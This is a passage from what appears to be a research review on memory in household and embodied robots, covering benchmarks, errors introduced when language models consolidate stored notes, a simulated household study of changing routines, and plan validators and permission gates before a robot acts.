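*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra's performance as a planner with "task memory" only and with what the paper calls a fixed working memory, apparently a set of lessons from earlier episodes. On 19 tasks from the EBench benchmark, the fixed working memory raised the mean score from 84.5 to 94.7 and cut average token use per episode from 3.82 million to 2.32 million. On a second benchmark, RoboDojo, it raised the success rate from 40.83% to 66.11%. The model did better with it on 20 of the 42 RoboDojo tasks, worse on four and equally well on 18.

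Memory can therefore still help a current model, especially on tasks it cannot yet do reliably. The experiment did not use the combination of stores in RoboMemory or BrainMem, so it cannot show whether their more elaborate designs are still worthwhile.

### What the brain analogy adds

Lei and colleagues argue that human memory is organised in layers, from brief sensory impressions to long-term knowledge, and that robots benefit from the same organisation. They criticise earlier systems for treating episodic and semantic memory as independent buffers, and use the brain's parallel pathways to explain why slow, sequential updates are a weakness. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, calls the comparison with the brain "a powerful lens". *CraniMem* (2026) cites RoboMemory as a reason to keep memory stores separate and to control what enters and leaves them.

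HippoRAG, a retrieval system for text, is probably the best example of a brain theory influencing what software computes. It draws on the idea that the hippocampus works as an index to memories stored elsewhere in the brain. According to *eMEM* (2026), which describes a robot memory with a similar motivation, HippoRAG searches a knowledge graph with personalised PageRank. This method starts from the items in the question and ranks others by how strongly the graph's links connect them to those items.

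The case is weaker for RoboMemory and BrainMem. Lei and colleagues place memory in the hippocampus and planning in the prefrontal cortex, whereas *The AI Hippocampus* compares an agent's memory to the prefrontal cortex. A designer could adopt either mapping without changing any code. The labels also hide the fact that RoboMemory's episodic and semantic memories use the same kind of database and the same update method. In *From Language to Action* (2026), a robot's "episodic memory" is an off-the-shelf vector database, and its "working memory" is the language model's context plus a scratchpad.

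The names of the stores do not match the terms in psychology very well. BrainMem's episodic memory includes facts such as "the kitchen contains a sink", which Tulving would have called semantic. Its semantic memory consists largely of advice on how to do things, which is closer to procedural memory.

Much of this work draws on complementary learning systems theory, published by McClelland and colleagues in 1995, which holds that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly while the neocortex learns from them slowly. RoboMemory and BrainMem also leave out the slow learning, a central part of the theory, and have a counterpart only to the fast storage. Lei and colleagues cite the 1995 work, but RoboMemory does not train its networks on what it has stored. Ma and colleagues present the absence of training as an advantage of BrainMem.

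Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental evidence on this in *RoboMME*. They based a robot benchmark on four categories from human memory: temporal (when something happened), spatial (where things are), object (which object is meant) and procedural (how to do something). They then added 14 versions of memory to the same VLA, π0.5, and tested them on 16 simulated tabletop tasks. If the human categories were a good guide to engineering, one form of memory might be expected to perform best in each category. The table compares written instructions that include image coordinates with stored features of past camera frames.

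| Task | Category | Written instructions | Past frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cube a set number of times | Temporal | 93% | 87% |
| Press a button when a moving cube reaches its target | Temporal | 0% | 42% |
| Uncover the right cube after watching all of them being covered | Spatial | 89% | 33% |
| Repeat a demonstrated pattern of movement | Procedural | 7% | 54% |

The first two tasks are in the same category but favour different forms of memory. Dai and colleagues conclude that the categories do not simply match the forms one to one. The form a task favoured depended more on whether the task relied on timing and movement or on a few clear events than on its category.

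These systems take ideas from the brain, but the comparison with the brain explains little about why they work. The ablations show that a spatial graph or a set of guidelines helps, and those results don't depend on the modules' brain-inspired names.

### Why recall within a task is weak evidence

RoboMME is one of two recent benchmarks that measure robot memory in detail. Its tasks last at most 1,300 steps. Without memory, π0.5 completed 17.93% of them, and the best of its 14 versions with memory completed 44.51%. People completed 90.5%, though they only had to choose the next action while a perfect controller carried it out.

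The other benchmark, *RoboMemArena* (Lei, Song and colleagues, 2026), comes from a different group than RoboMemory, although both first authors are named Lei. It has 26 simulated tasks, with an average length of 1,076 steps, and five tasks on a physical robot. The robot has to move objects between identical containers, remember what is in closed drawers, count repeated actions, or reuse a place from an earlier step. By the researchers' count, 104 of the 151 subtasks (68.9%) depend on something that the current view does not show.

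| What guided the robot | Tasks completed in simulation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as planner, without robot training | 8.7% |
| π0.5, without memory | 21.5% |
| PrediMem, the researchers' own memory system | 38.5% |
| Correct guidance supplied by the benchmark | 46.1% |

In the last row, the robot received correct guidance throughout and still failed more than half of the tasks, so much of the difficulty lies in carrying out the movements. GPT-5.4's low score suggests that a capable general model cannot simply take over managing a robot's memory, though the comparison is somewhat uneven because PrediMem's planner had been trained on data from the benchmark.

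These benchmarks help researchers build robots that can finish a long task, but they provide little evidence about memory across sessions. The robot usually knows its task while it is deciding what to remember. In the invented household, by contrast, the robot sees the bottle on Monday before anyone has asked for the pills. The tests also end within minutes, before the store fills with weeks of similar records, and nobody rearranges the room while the robot is switched off.

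A memory that works within a task can do harm when it carries over to the next episode. *MemBodied* (2026) describes a VLA with a compact internal memory that normally resets before each episode. In an exploratory test that kept the memory between episodes, average success on five tasks fell from 50.0% to 36.8%. The largest drop, from 40% to 18%, was on a task where the robot must return a block to its starting position. Information about the block's earlier positions probably interfered with the current one. The model had been trained only with resets, so training it on longer histories might have avoided the problem.

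*EvoMemBench* (2026) therefore tests memory within and across episodes separately, although its household part uses the text-only world of ALFWorld. *MemTransfer* (2026) points out that earlier tests across episodes did not control how a robot's past experience related to the task it was tested on. RoboMemory's physical experiment is an extreme case because the past experience was the same task, so the result cannot show whether searching for a banana helps the robot find a cup.

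*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) comes closer to the pill-bottle problem. It gives the robot a history and then a task, and in some of the histories objects move. In one example, a book moves from a bed to a box and then to a desk, and the robot fails if it goes back to the bed. But this robot's history includes the book's final position, while the invented robot did not see the daughter move the bottle.

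## Consolidation: what is lost when a model rewrites its memory

In most of the systems described so far, a language model rewrites stored records in a shorter form, which researchers call consolidation. H²-EMV builds summaries and lets the details expire, RoboMemory condenses old steps, and BrainMem extracts guidelines from task logs. Consolidation saves space, but the model has to predict what a later request will need.

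### Why systems rewrite their records

A planner's context window is limited, and processing each token takes time and money, so a robot cannot reread its whole history before each step. Within one task, the goal makes it fairly clear what to keep. Torne and colleagues had their summaries leave out the colours of three bowls and record only which cabinet the bowls went into. The planner in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps an object's colour and location until it has finished with the object, then shortens the entry to a past-tense statement.

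Across sessions, the robot has to select what to store before anyone asks for anything. Suppose the example household has ten objects, each equally likely to be in any of eight rooms. Recording one object's room takes 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. That would be enough if the resident's request were available in advance. Without it, to be sure of answering, the robot has to record the rooms of all ten objects, which takes 30 bits.

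Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, prove that any memory smaller than the information a task requires must produce errors, whatever its format. They argue that two things matter most in practice: whether the system knows the question when it decides what to keep, and whether it can recover what it discarded. A nightly summary is usually written before the question is known, and the discarded material can be recovered only if the original log still exists.

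### How errors enter

Rewriting also changes the information it keeps. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used another model to judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain. Depending on the model, certainty changed in 30% to 49% of outputs on average, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences repeatedly, it raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. These rates are approximate, because people agreed only weakly on which of two texts sounded more certain. In the invented household, "a bottle that may be the resident's pills" could become "the resident's pills" within a few nights.

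Summaries also tend to lose the source of a claim. Ding and colleagues describe this loss of provenance as a trade-off for compactness, and Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, a preprint by an independent researcher, shows how it prevents later corrections. In one example, an order contains seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each. A model accepts a false claim that the pens cost $27 in total and calculates an order total of $55. If its memory keeps that total but drops the prices, the model can't work out the correct total, $46, even when told that the pen figure is wrong. Four of the eight models Kwon tested tended to repeat the wrong value in this situation, and the others declined to answer. The correction was possible when a memory of the same length kept the prices instead.

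Each rewrite also starts from the previous version, so the model treats old mistakes as evidence. *KEEPER* (2026) calls the persistence of such mistakes self-consistency bias.

Facts can also disappear simply because a summary is too long. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact, a user's favourite skincare brand, through repeated summaries. The brand was at word 136 of 340 in session 8 and at word 1,164 of 1,255 by session 30. Over the next five sessions, every new summary exceeded the word limit, and the brand was lost when the software cut off the end.

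The loss can also be sudden. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a memory that shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single rewrite. Task accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without memory. The paper's system, ACE, keeps separate entries and merges changes with ordinary code, so the model never rewrites the whole text at once.

### Useful records, faulty lessons

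In the main tests of *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave the model correct solutions to learn from, which ruled out bad experiences as the cause of any decline in its memory. The tests used puzzles in which a solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and writes a program that applies it.

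Their main result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model read the correct solutions to those same puzzles and updated its written lessons after each one. After ten passes it could solve only 10 of the 19. (The paper's abstract reports a 54% failure rate, but 54% is the success rate in the results.) When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved 18.

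The drop from 19 to 10 overstates the damage because the researchers had picked puzzles the model got right, and some of those successes were probably luck. In ten repeats, even the version that read all the solutions together averaged only 70%, against 56% for the one that updated after each puzzle. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. Puzzle selection cannot explain the fall between the first pass and the tenth.

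The researchers restricted what the model could do when updating its lessons, to find out which part of the process caused the harm. The table shows each version's accuracy on new puzzles of the same kinds. The versions that wrote lessons were tested after 400 updates.

| What the solver could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Lessons that the model could rewrite after every puzzle | 43.2% |
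| Lessons that it could only add to, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it could add or delete but not edit | 64.0% |
| Lessons that it could only add to, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| The original solutions | 76.6% |

Editing old lessons hurt performance, as did reading them while writing new ones. Even the best set of lessons scored below the original solutions, so the first summary had already lost useful information. Hiding old lessons from the model is impractical because the store fills up with duplicates. Updating less often helped, and accuracy was 59.0% when the model revised its lessons after every 32 puzzles instead of after every one.

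The lessons went wrong when the model merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle or dropped the condition under which a lesson applied. In ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household, lessons carried over wrongly between similar kinds of task, such as between moving an object and cleaning an object before moving it, and misled the agent.

Keeping records of past runs often worked better than distilling lessons from them. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 52% of tasks without memory and 91% with all the records in its context window. With three published methods for distilling lessons from the same runs, it succeeded in 57% to 75%. The paper calls the records raw, but its tables label them "summarized", so a model seems to have condensed each one once and not revised it afterward.

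Distilled lessons did outperform records in some cases. On AppWorld, a test using simulated everyday apps, ACE brought Claude Haiku 4.5 to 74%, while no set of records got it above 70%. But ACE's use of separate entries did not reliably prevent decline. With GPT-5.4-mini, ACE's AppWorld score ended 50 points below its peak.

These agents were all software, and the rules of their tasks never changed. In a home, a fact can stop being true one month and become true again the next.

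### A household where an old routine returns

Wang and Srivastava (2026) tested that case at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* Their simulated households have two or three residents, eight or nine rooms, and 76 to 104 objects. The residents follow their normal routine for the first 13 days. On days 14 to 23, one resident is ill and stays at home, so their belongings tend to be in different places. For example, a glass is more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand than in the kitchen. Then the normal routine returns. In a 50-day version, the same resident falls ill again on days 32 to 41.

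Several times a day, the robot has to find a particular object, and it may look in up to three rooms. It records every object and resident in each room it looks into, with the time. Nobody tells it about the illness. Wang and Srivastava compared five ways of choosing where to look:

- Last-seen uses no language model. It lists every room where the robot has seen the object, newest first, and tries them in that order.
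- The claim store is a set of notes that a language model revises each night. Each note has a condition under which it should hold, such as a time of day. The model chooses a room from the notes alone.
- The ACE-style playbook also relies on notes alone, and adapts the method of Zhang, Hu and colleagues.
- History only gives the model up to forty of the latest sightings of the object, and no notes.
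- History and notes gives it both.

The main test used ten households, with eight questions a day for 31 days, or 2,480 questions for each method.

| Method | What it chooses from | Right in the first room | Found within three rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and notes | Past sightings and notes | 85.6% | 96.6% |
| History only | Past sightings | 85.2% | 95.9% |
| Last-seen | List of rooms | 82.1% | 95.0% |
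| Claim store | Notes | 77.0% | 86.9% |
| ACE-style playbook | Notes | 76.0% | 85.3% |

In every household, a short rule with no language model beat both methods that relied on notes. The differences among the top three rows are too small to be reliable, so writing notes in addition to keeping the history brought no measurable improvement. The notes were still useful to the claim store, which scored over 20 points lower when the model could not read them.

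Part of last-seen's lead comes from updating its list after every room, while the model revises its notes only at night. When Wang and Srivastava updated last-seen only at night too, it did no better than the claim store at choosing the first room. A second experiment measured the effects of fresh information and old records separately. A rerun of the claim store was right 75.8% of the time. Adding the current day's sightings raised this to 79.9%, and then adding the older ones raised it to 84.1%, so the two helped about equally.

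With the notes, the robot also made poor use of what it had seen. For 96% of the questions about moved objects on the second to fourth days of the illness, the robot with the claim store had already seen the object in its new place. It still chose the right room first on only 62% of those questions.

### The second illness, with and without the first

If a memory has kept something from the first illness, the robot's accuracy should fall less when the second one begins. The next table is from the 50-day test, with three households and 24 questions a day, and covers 14 objects that change rooms during the illness. Each number is the fall in first-room accuracy, in percentage points, from the four days before.

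| Method | First illness begins | Second illness begins | Second illness, with the first deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-seen | 59 | 31 | 61 |
| History only | 47 | 25 | 33 |
| History and notes | 57 | 29 | 45 |
| Claim store | 51 | 48 | not tested |
| ACE-style playbook | 66 | 63 | not tested |

The three methods that kept past sightings fell about half as far in the second illness as in the first, while the two that relied on notes fell almost as far. Last-seen failed to find the object on 21 of 27 questions on the first day of the first illness and on 6 of 24 on the first day of the second. The claim store failed on 14 questions the first time and 16 the second.

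For the last column, Wang and Srivastava replayed the 50 days with the same households and questions. The robot still searched on days 14 to 23, but they discarded every sighting from those days as it arrived. Without those records, last-seen found the object on only 7 of the 24 questions when the second illness began, down from 18. Its improvement had come entirely from what it stored during the first illness. The two history methods lost only part of their improvement, perhaps because the robot often sees a moved object in its new room within hours and can relearn the change that day.

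Last-seen's list probably helps by giving the robot a second place to try. On the first morning of the new illness, the robot still looks in the kitchen first, but it tries the bedroom soon after. Once it finds the glass there, it answers later questions that day correctly on the first try. The nightly version has the same old rooms on its list but can't use a morning's discovery that afternoon. Its score fell slightly further the second time (47 points) than the first (41).

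These results come from three simulated households, with only 4 to 11 questions in each on the day the second illness began, and the margins of error are wide. In the deletion test, the fall grew by 29 points for last-seen, give or take 26, and for the two history methods the margin is larger than the change. The data can support little more than the direction of the improvement at the second illness, which is how Wang and Srivastava present it.

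The simulated robot also recognises everything in a room perfectly. The study used one kind of change, two notes-only designs, and one fairly small language model (Qwen3.8-27B) with its reasoning mode switched off. A stronger model might write better notes.

### The cause that dropped out of the notes

A week after the first illness, the three methods that write notes held 426 notes placing an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. The condition was a time of day in 238 of these notes, "always" in 133, something else in 43, and a person being at home in 12, which is also true on healthy days. There was no record of the illness in any of them. One note about the resident's glass was updated when the glass moved to the bedroom and again when it returned to its usual place, and by then the bedroom was no longer in the note.

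Wang and Srivastava then told the model, in eight runs of history and notes, on the night before the illness, that a resident was unwell and staying at home, and asked what would change. It predicted well, and the next day 47 of 59 questions about that person's belongings had their answer in a room it had named.

But in seven of the eight runs, a later update dropped the cause. In one run, all 11 predictions had been correct, but the robot had also seen the resident once in his office. That night the model dropped the idea that he was unwell and recorded, as though it were a permanent fact, that his glass stood on the bedroom nightstand during the day. The nightly update included only that day's sightings and the existing notes, so the model could not check its conclusion against sightings from earlier days.

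Three of the seven runs lost the cause within three nights, while the resident was still ill. The other four lost it between nights 17 and 28, and some of those updates may have come after he recovered. After his recovery, it was correct to stop expecting his things in the bedroom, but the note should have kept the pattern for his next illness. Wang and Srivastava do not claim that this loss explains the poor results at the second illness, since they told the model the cause only in these separate runs.

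The same could happen with the invented pill bottle. Suppose the daughter moved it to the bedroom drawer because the resident had flu. The memory "The pills are in the bedroom drawer" would be correct that week but wrong after the resident recovered. "The pills are in the drawer when the resident is ill in bed" would remain useful, but the robot can store it only if it detects the illness, and the model must then keep the condition in every later rewrite.

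### The case for summaries

Raw records have a weakness too, because they keep old and new values side by side. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested software agents on facts that change, such as addresses and schedules. Agents that retrieved stored records often saw both versions, with nothing to show which was newer, and sometimes picked the old one. Agents that used summaries did better because the model rewrote the summaries after every episode, which removed the old value. This advantage matters most for facts that do not change back. For facts that do, dating the records, as the UCLA study did with its sightings, avoids much of the confusion.

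Summaries also become more useful as a history grows. Forty sightings of one glass fit easily into a prompt, but answering a question such as "what did you do last month?" requires a much broader record. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that an agent cannot add raw records forever and will eventually need to generalise. They recommend consolidating selectively and keeping the raw records as evidence, so that the model can return to them when a summary is wrong.

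### Keeping records or keeping less about people

In the UCLA study, a sighting took about 200 bytes and a day's sightings took less than 75 KB, or about 27 MB a year, so there was no need to discard any to save space. Real camera images would take far more space than these short text entries. Reading the history took fewer tokens than reading the notes, at about 2,900 per choice of room against 3,500 for the claim store, which also needed a long update every night.

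The stronger reason to keep less is privacy. The robot's log records which residents were in which room, and when. After a year, it would show when people sleep, when they are away and who visits whose bedroom. A reader could notice that one resident spent ten days at home and suspect illness, even if no entry mentions it. A household may reasonably want such records to expire, as they do in H²-EMV, and people may have a legal right to have them erased.

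Forgetting has a measurable downside, however. The robot's last sightings from the first illness were nine days old when the second began, so a rule that deleted every record after a week would have removed all the sightings from the first illness, much as the deletion test did.

Summaries do not solve the privacy problem either. The note that would have helped most, "his things are in the bedroom when he is ill", is a plain statement about someone's health, and it is easier to read and pass on than hundreds of sightings of a glass.

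Last-seen is a better compromise than either. It needs only an ordered list of rooms for each object, without residents' names or a record of their movements, and it still found objects within three rooms 95% of the time. Such a list can reveal something about a person's habits, but much less than the full log. It cannot be used to answer questions about the past, such as whether the resident took her pills on Monday.

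## From a stored item to a physical action

A stored entry affects a household only when the robot acts on it. When the resident of the invented household asks for her pills on Thursday, Monday's outdated sighting of the bottle on the kitchen shelf goes through six steps, and it can cause trouble at each one:

1. The software turns the request into a query, such as "pill bottle". If the vision software recorded the bottle as a "white jar", the search may miss it.
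2. A retrieval rule ranks the stored items. The outdated sighting may rank above a newer one, as it did in the earlier example with embeddings.
3. The top items enter the planner's context window. If the software leaves out the dates, the planner can't tell that the sighting is three days old.
4. The planner writes a plan: drive to the kitchen, pick up the bottle, take it to the resident. The plan is sensible given the sighting, but the bottle is elsewhere.
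5. Other software checks whether the robot can and may carry out the plan. The kitchen exists, the robot's hand is free and the resident may have her own pills, so the plan passes.
6. The executor moves the robot, which finds an empty shelf or picks up a different bottle.

If a stored location is outdated, the robot usually wastes a trip, because its camera can show that the shelf is empty. A false memory of what an object is can do more harm. Suppose the store contains "the blue bottle holds the resident's pills", but the pills in it are her daughter's. The robot will find the blue bottle where it expects to, and unless it reads the label, it will see nothing that contradicts the memory.

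### How HomeBody fetches medicine

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in a real kitchen that involved a similar request. In this system, from Stanford and Caltech, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controls a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall. The researchers first told the robot to explore the kitchen, which it had never seen. Astra chose where to look, and the software saved video, depth-camera images, laser scans and the robot's joint positions. Astra used these recordings to build a digital twin, a 3D copy of the kitchen in simulation software.

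A person then asked the robot to fetch their forgotten medicine and throw out a spoiled carton. The medicine was out of sight, so Astra used keyframes, selected images from the exploration, to locate the drawer. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that nobody told the robot where the tablets were. The researchers' account of the demonstration does not specify whether a keyframe showed the medicine in the drawer or Astra inferred it was there.

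HomeBody has no VLA between the planner and the robot's movements. Astra calls ready-made skills and chooses a target for each. In one skill, the robot follows a route to a point on the map. In another, it uses its camera to line up with a drawer handle, hooks the handle and walks backward to open the drawer. In a third, it reaches in and lifts out the object.

The destination therefore comes from memory, while the live camera view guides the hand. The drawer skill can correct the error if the robot stops slightly to one side of the drawer, but the robot will still open the old drawer if someone has moved the medicine to another room. Each skill reports its result to Astra, which can revise the plan, but every image from the exploration would predate the move. The robot would probably have to rummage to find the misplaced medicine, and 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), an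 article from the Chinese technology press, notes that it does no rummaging in its tidying video.

Huh and colleagues call this memory persistent because the robot retains what it has seen after objects leave its view. HomeBody also saves what the robot records while exploring, and has shown that these records can guide a later task. Since the images and digital twin are files outside the model's context window, a robot could presumably reload them after a restart, but neither demonstration, as the researchers describe them, includes a restart or a return on another day. According to Berliner Zeitung, the team has so far shown two tasks in a single laboratory kitchen.

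### PHILIA's gates before motion

PHILIA, the Astribot system, puts explicit checks between its memory and its motors. Its long-term memory is a set of Markdown files, a method taken from the open-source assistant OpenClaw. Some files hold lasting facts, preferences and instructions, while others are dated notes on each day's interactions. In an example from *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots*, a user mentions that he usually has sandwiches and espresso for breakfast. When he later gives the robot a related task, the software searches the files and gives the planner only the relevant lines.

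The planner uses those lines as background. It also asks the robot for its current view before requesting an action. Three gates apply before any motion:

- Authorisation checks whether the rules allow the request.
- Confirmation checks whether a person has approved the action, if it needs approval.
- Readiness checks the robot's own state, such as whether it is connected, knows its position, has a map and is in a suitable posture.

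Each robot can run only one motion task at a time, and a stop command affects only the robot it is meant for.

The Astribot team tested how well the software routes requests, using 483 sentences in Chinese and English. With Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the deployed version, the software chose the right capability for 92% of the robot requests and correctly rejected all 115 sentences unrelated to robots. The experiments did not test the gates, so they don't show how often the gates would stop a bad action. The team also left evaluating permissions for several users to future work. Those permissions would matter in a home where the resident, her daughter and a visitor might all ask for medicine.

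### A validator that checks the plan

*ADM-Planner* (Xiao, Ji and Feroskhan, 2026) checks the plan itself. Its robot collects drink containers and delivers each to the right station. The robot's memory has one current record per object, with the object's type, position, status, confidence, time of last update and source. A language model receives a limited number of these records and writes a sequence of skills, such as "navigate, approach, grasp".

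A deterministic validator then examines the sequence. It is ordinary code, so the same plan and the same memory always give the same verdict. The validator checks that:

- every skill exists and has the right kind of inputs
- every object in the plan is in the memory
- the robot is not already carrying something when it is supposed to pick something up
- the object's status allows the action, so the robot does not collect a container it has already delivered
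- the station accepts that type of object.

The software rejects a plan that fails any of these tests. If the plan passes, the executor checks the next action against the latest memory, carries it out and records the result before continuing.

If the invented robot had both PHILIA's gates and a validator like this one, they could stop some mistakes but not others:

| Planned action (invented) | Problem | What could stop it before the robot moves |
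|---|---|---|
| Unlock the medicine safe | The robot has no skill for this | Validator |
| Pick up the pill bottle while holding a mug | The robot's hand is full | Validator |
| Bring the resident's pills to a visitor | The visitor may not have them | Authorisation gate, if it has a rule for this |
| Drive to the kitchen after losing track of its own position | The robot could end up anywhere | Readiness gate |
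| Fetch the pills from the kitchen shelf | The bottle is now in the bedroom drawer | Only a person who knows it has moved |
| Bring the blue bottle as the resident's pills | It contains her daughter's pills | Only a person who knows whose pills they are |

In the last two rows, the action is possible and permitted, but the memory is wrong. The validator can't detect the error because it compares the plan with the same memory the planner used. Checking again before each step helps only if a new observation has since corrected the memory.

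The confirmation gate could catch both mistakes, depending on how the software words the question. If the robot asks, "Shall I fetch your pills?", the resident will say yes. If it asks, "Shall I fetch your pills from the kitchen shelf, where I saw them on Monday?", she may remember that her daughter moved them.

Xiao and colleagues did not test their validator separately, so they have no figure for how many bad plans it stops.

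### Correcting the memory while the robot works

ADM-Planner handles outdated locations mainly by updating its memory. It replans whenever an update changes something the rest of the plan depends on. If the robot learns that the pill bottle has moved, it drops the trip to the kitchen, but learning that a mug has moved would not interrupt the trip.

Old sightings also lose weight. When a new sighting of the same object arrives, or when the planner needs a location, the software multiplies the support for each older location by

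e^(−Δt / β)

Here Δt is the time since the last update and β sets how quickly support fades. Suppose Monday's sighting of the bottle had a support of 0.9, and the planner receives only locations with a support of at least 0.5. If β is three days, the support on Thursday is 0.9 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.33, so the planner receives no location and the robot has to search or ask. If β is thirty days, the support is 0.9 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.81, and the robot drives to the kitchen. The drawback of a short β is that the robot would lose the location just as quickly if the bottle had not moved.

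Ranking can favour the wrong record even when the robot has seen the bottle in its new place. The software treats a new sighting as the same object only if it is within a set distance of the old one. A bottle that moves from the kitchen to the bedroom would therefore probably become a second bottle in the memory. The software ranks records by

s = support / (1 + distance from the robot)

If β is thirty days and the robot is one metre from the shelf and eight metres from the drawer, the old record of the shelf scores 0.81 / 2 ≈ 0.41 and a fresh record of the drawer scores 0.9 / 9 = 0.10. The planner may receive both records, but the outdated one comes first. Once the robot has looked at the shelf and confirmed that the bottle is gone, the software deletes that location.

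Xiao and colleagues compared several kinds of memory in two simulations in which containers moved during the mission. The first also included false and delayed reports, and the second simulated the physics of driving and grasping.

| Memory | Missions completed, first simulation | Missions completed, physics simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 100 | – |
| Starting positions only | 62 of 100 | 10 of 20 |
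| Every observation kept | 97 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ADM-Planner | 100 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Perfect information | 100 of 100 | – |

Keeping every observation worked almost as well as ADM-Planner's selection, so most of the improvement over starting positions came from updating the memory at all. Selecting records mainly made the planner's input much shorter. In the physics simulation, ADM-Planner also cut the average number of trips to outdated locations from 0.9 to 0.4 per mission, but successful missions took 233 seconds instead of 208. In the first simulation, a fixed rule chose the next container in place of a language model, so those results are evidence about memory rather than about the validator.

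ADM-Planner completed all three of its simulated missions with GPT-5 Mini as the planner. In physical trials, the robot delivered five containers in each of four settings, including a cluttered one and one at night. All the tests measured memory within a single mission, not across sessions.

### Memory shared between robots

In ADM-Planner's physical trials, two robots also contributed to one memory. The ground robot knew about only one of the five containers at the start. A small drone spotted others from above, and its reports updated the ground robot's memory. In a home, a second robot that passed the open bedroom drawer could update the first robot's memory in the same way and save it a trip to the kitchen.

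*A semantic autonomy framework for VLM-integrated indoor mobile robots* (Abaza, Staicu and Doicin, 2026) describes two wheeled robots that share information more processed than sightings. They drive around one floor of a university building in Bucharest, using a map with 24 stopping points. When someone asks for a place in ordinary words, the software first tries fixed rules, such as matching the name of a room or object. If the rules fail, a vision-language model chooses a stopping point, and the software logs the choice.

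Later, the software looks for repeated requests in the log. It turns a request and its usual destination into a reusable rule if three conditions hold:

- The request appears at least three times.
- At least 80% of those requests led to the same destination.
- The vision-language model chose a destination that the system accepted at least once.

The software compiles these rules into a short file called a digest. A person then installs the digest for a second robot, with no direct transfer between the robots. Both robots' memory and reasoning software runs on the same workstation, so the person installs the digest by choosing which file the second robot's software will load when it next starts.

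To compare a new request with a stored one, the software divides the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two. They match if the score is at least 0.75. If the stored request is "find blue pill bottle" and the new one is "find pill bottle", the score is 3/4 = 0.75, so they match. The robot would go to the blue bottle's location even though the person hadn't asked for the blue one. "Find red pill bottle" scores 3/5 = 0.6 and does not match. The best match must also score at least 0.10 higher than any match with a different destination. Requests with a negation, such as "not the kitchen", go to the vision-language model instead.

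The physical test of sharing was small. The researchers created one rule from one robot's requests and installed it for the other, which then used it for four requests without calling the vision-language model. The broader measurements were mixed:

- The fixed rules and the digest together resolved 112 of 216 decisions without the vision-language model, in under a millisecond of computing time each.
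- On 28 instructions that the researchers had written and sealed in advance, the full system gave 17 acceptable answers. It resolved five of the 28 without the model, and one of those five was wrong.
- In an offline comparison, reusing stored rules for five familiar requests made decisions faster and more consistent with the memory. Consistency with the memory would be just as high if the memory were wrong.

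### How sharing gains time and spreads mistakes

Sharing saves the second robot from having to learn everything again, but it can also pass on the first robot's mistakes. Abaza and colleagues state that their conditions for a rule test whether the answers are stable, not whether they are true. With only three or four requests, all of them must lead to the same destination, because three out of four is only 75%, which is too low. If the model sent the robot to the same wrong room 60% of the time, independently on each request, it would choose that room three times in a row with a probability of 0.6³ ≈ 22%. The risk may well be higher in practice, because the same model given the same map will tend to repeat its mistakes.

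The log then tends to reinforce the rule. The software counts every logged decision about a request, including those made with the stored rule, and it combines the logs of both robots. A wrong rule supported by four out of five decisions would be supported by 14 out of 15 after ten more uses, unless the person selecting the logs left those uses out. After the robot arrives, the system can take a picture to check whether the expected object is there, but the result is not one of the conditions for making a rule.

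The design by Abaza and colleagues lets robots share knowledge of the environment and of requests, but keeps a separate record of each robot's hardware and capabilities. The same division would make sense in the invented household, because the bottle's location is the same for every robot, while lifting the drawer handle by 1 cm may work for only one kind of gripper.

PHILIA shares its memory more directly, because a single assistant controls all the robots and uses one set of files. In a demonstration, one robot cleaned a table while another lifted a garbage bag. The robots also share a map and a list of named places. To add a robot to a mapped home, an operator drives it to a marked spot so the software can align the robot's coordinates with the saved map. The operator must repeat this whenever the robot's navigation software restarts. If the alignment is off, the robot will go to the wrong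 place even when the shared memory is right.

The assistant also has to choose the right robot. The deployed model chose correctly in 54 of the 65 test requests that named a robot (83%). The team has so far used the system only with Astribot's own S1 robots.

In the invented household with two robots, a false note about the pills in PHILIA's shared files can mislead both robots as soon as their planner retrieves it, but one correction also reaches both. With a digest, the mistake reaches the second robot only when someone installs the file, and it stays there until someone installs a new one. A deliberately planted entry would spread in the same ways, and deleting it from the first robot would not remove a copy that the second had received in a digest.

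When two robots rely on the same sighting, their agreement may also look like independent confirmation. ADM-Planner avoids part of this problem by giving more weight to the robot's own observations. It discards reports from elsewhere if their confidence is too low, and a verified sighting by the robot's own camera replaces earlier beliefs about where an object is.

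## Inspecting what a robot remembers

Suppose the invented robot brings the resident her daughter's pills. Anyone looking into the mistake has three questions to answer about its memory:

- What does the memory contain? It might include the entry "the blue bottle holds the resident's pills".
- Which items caused this action? It could have been that entry, or a saved skill for fetching pills that never checks the label.
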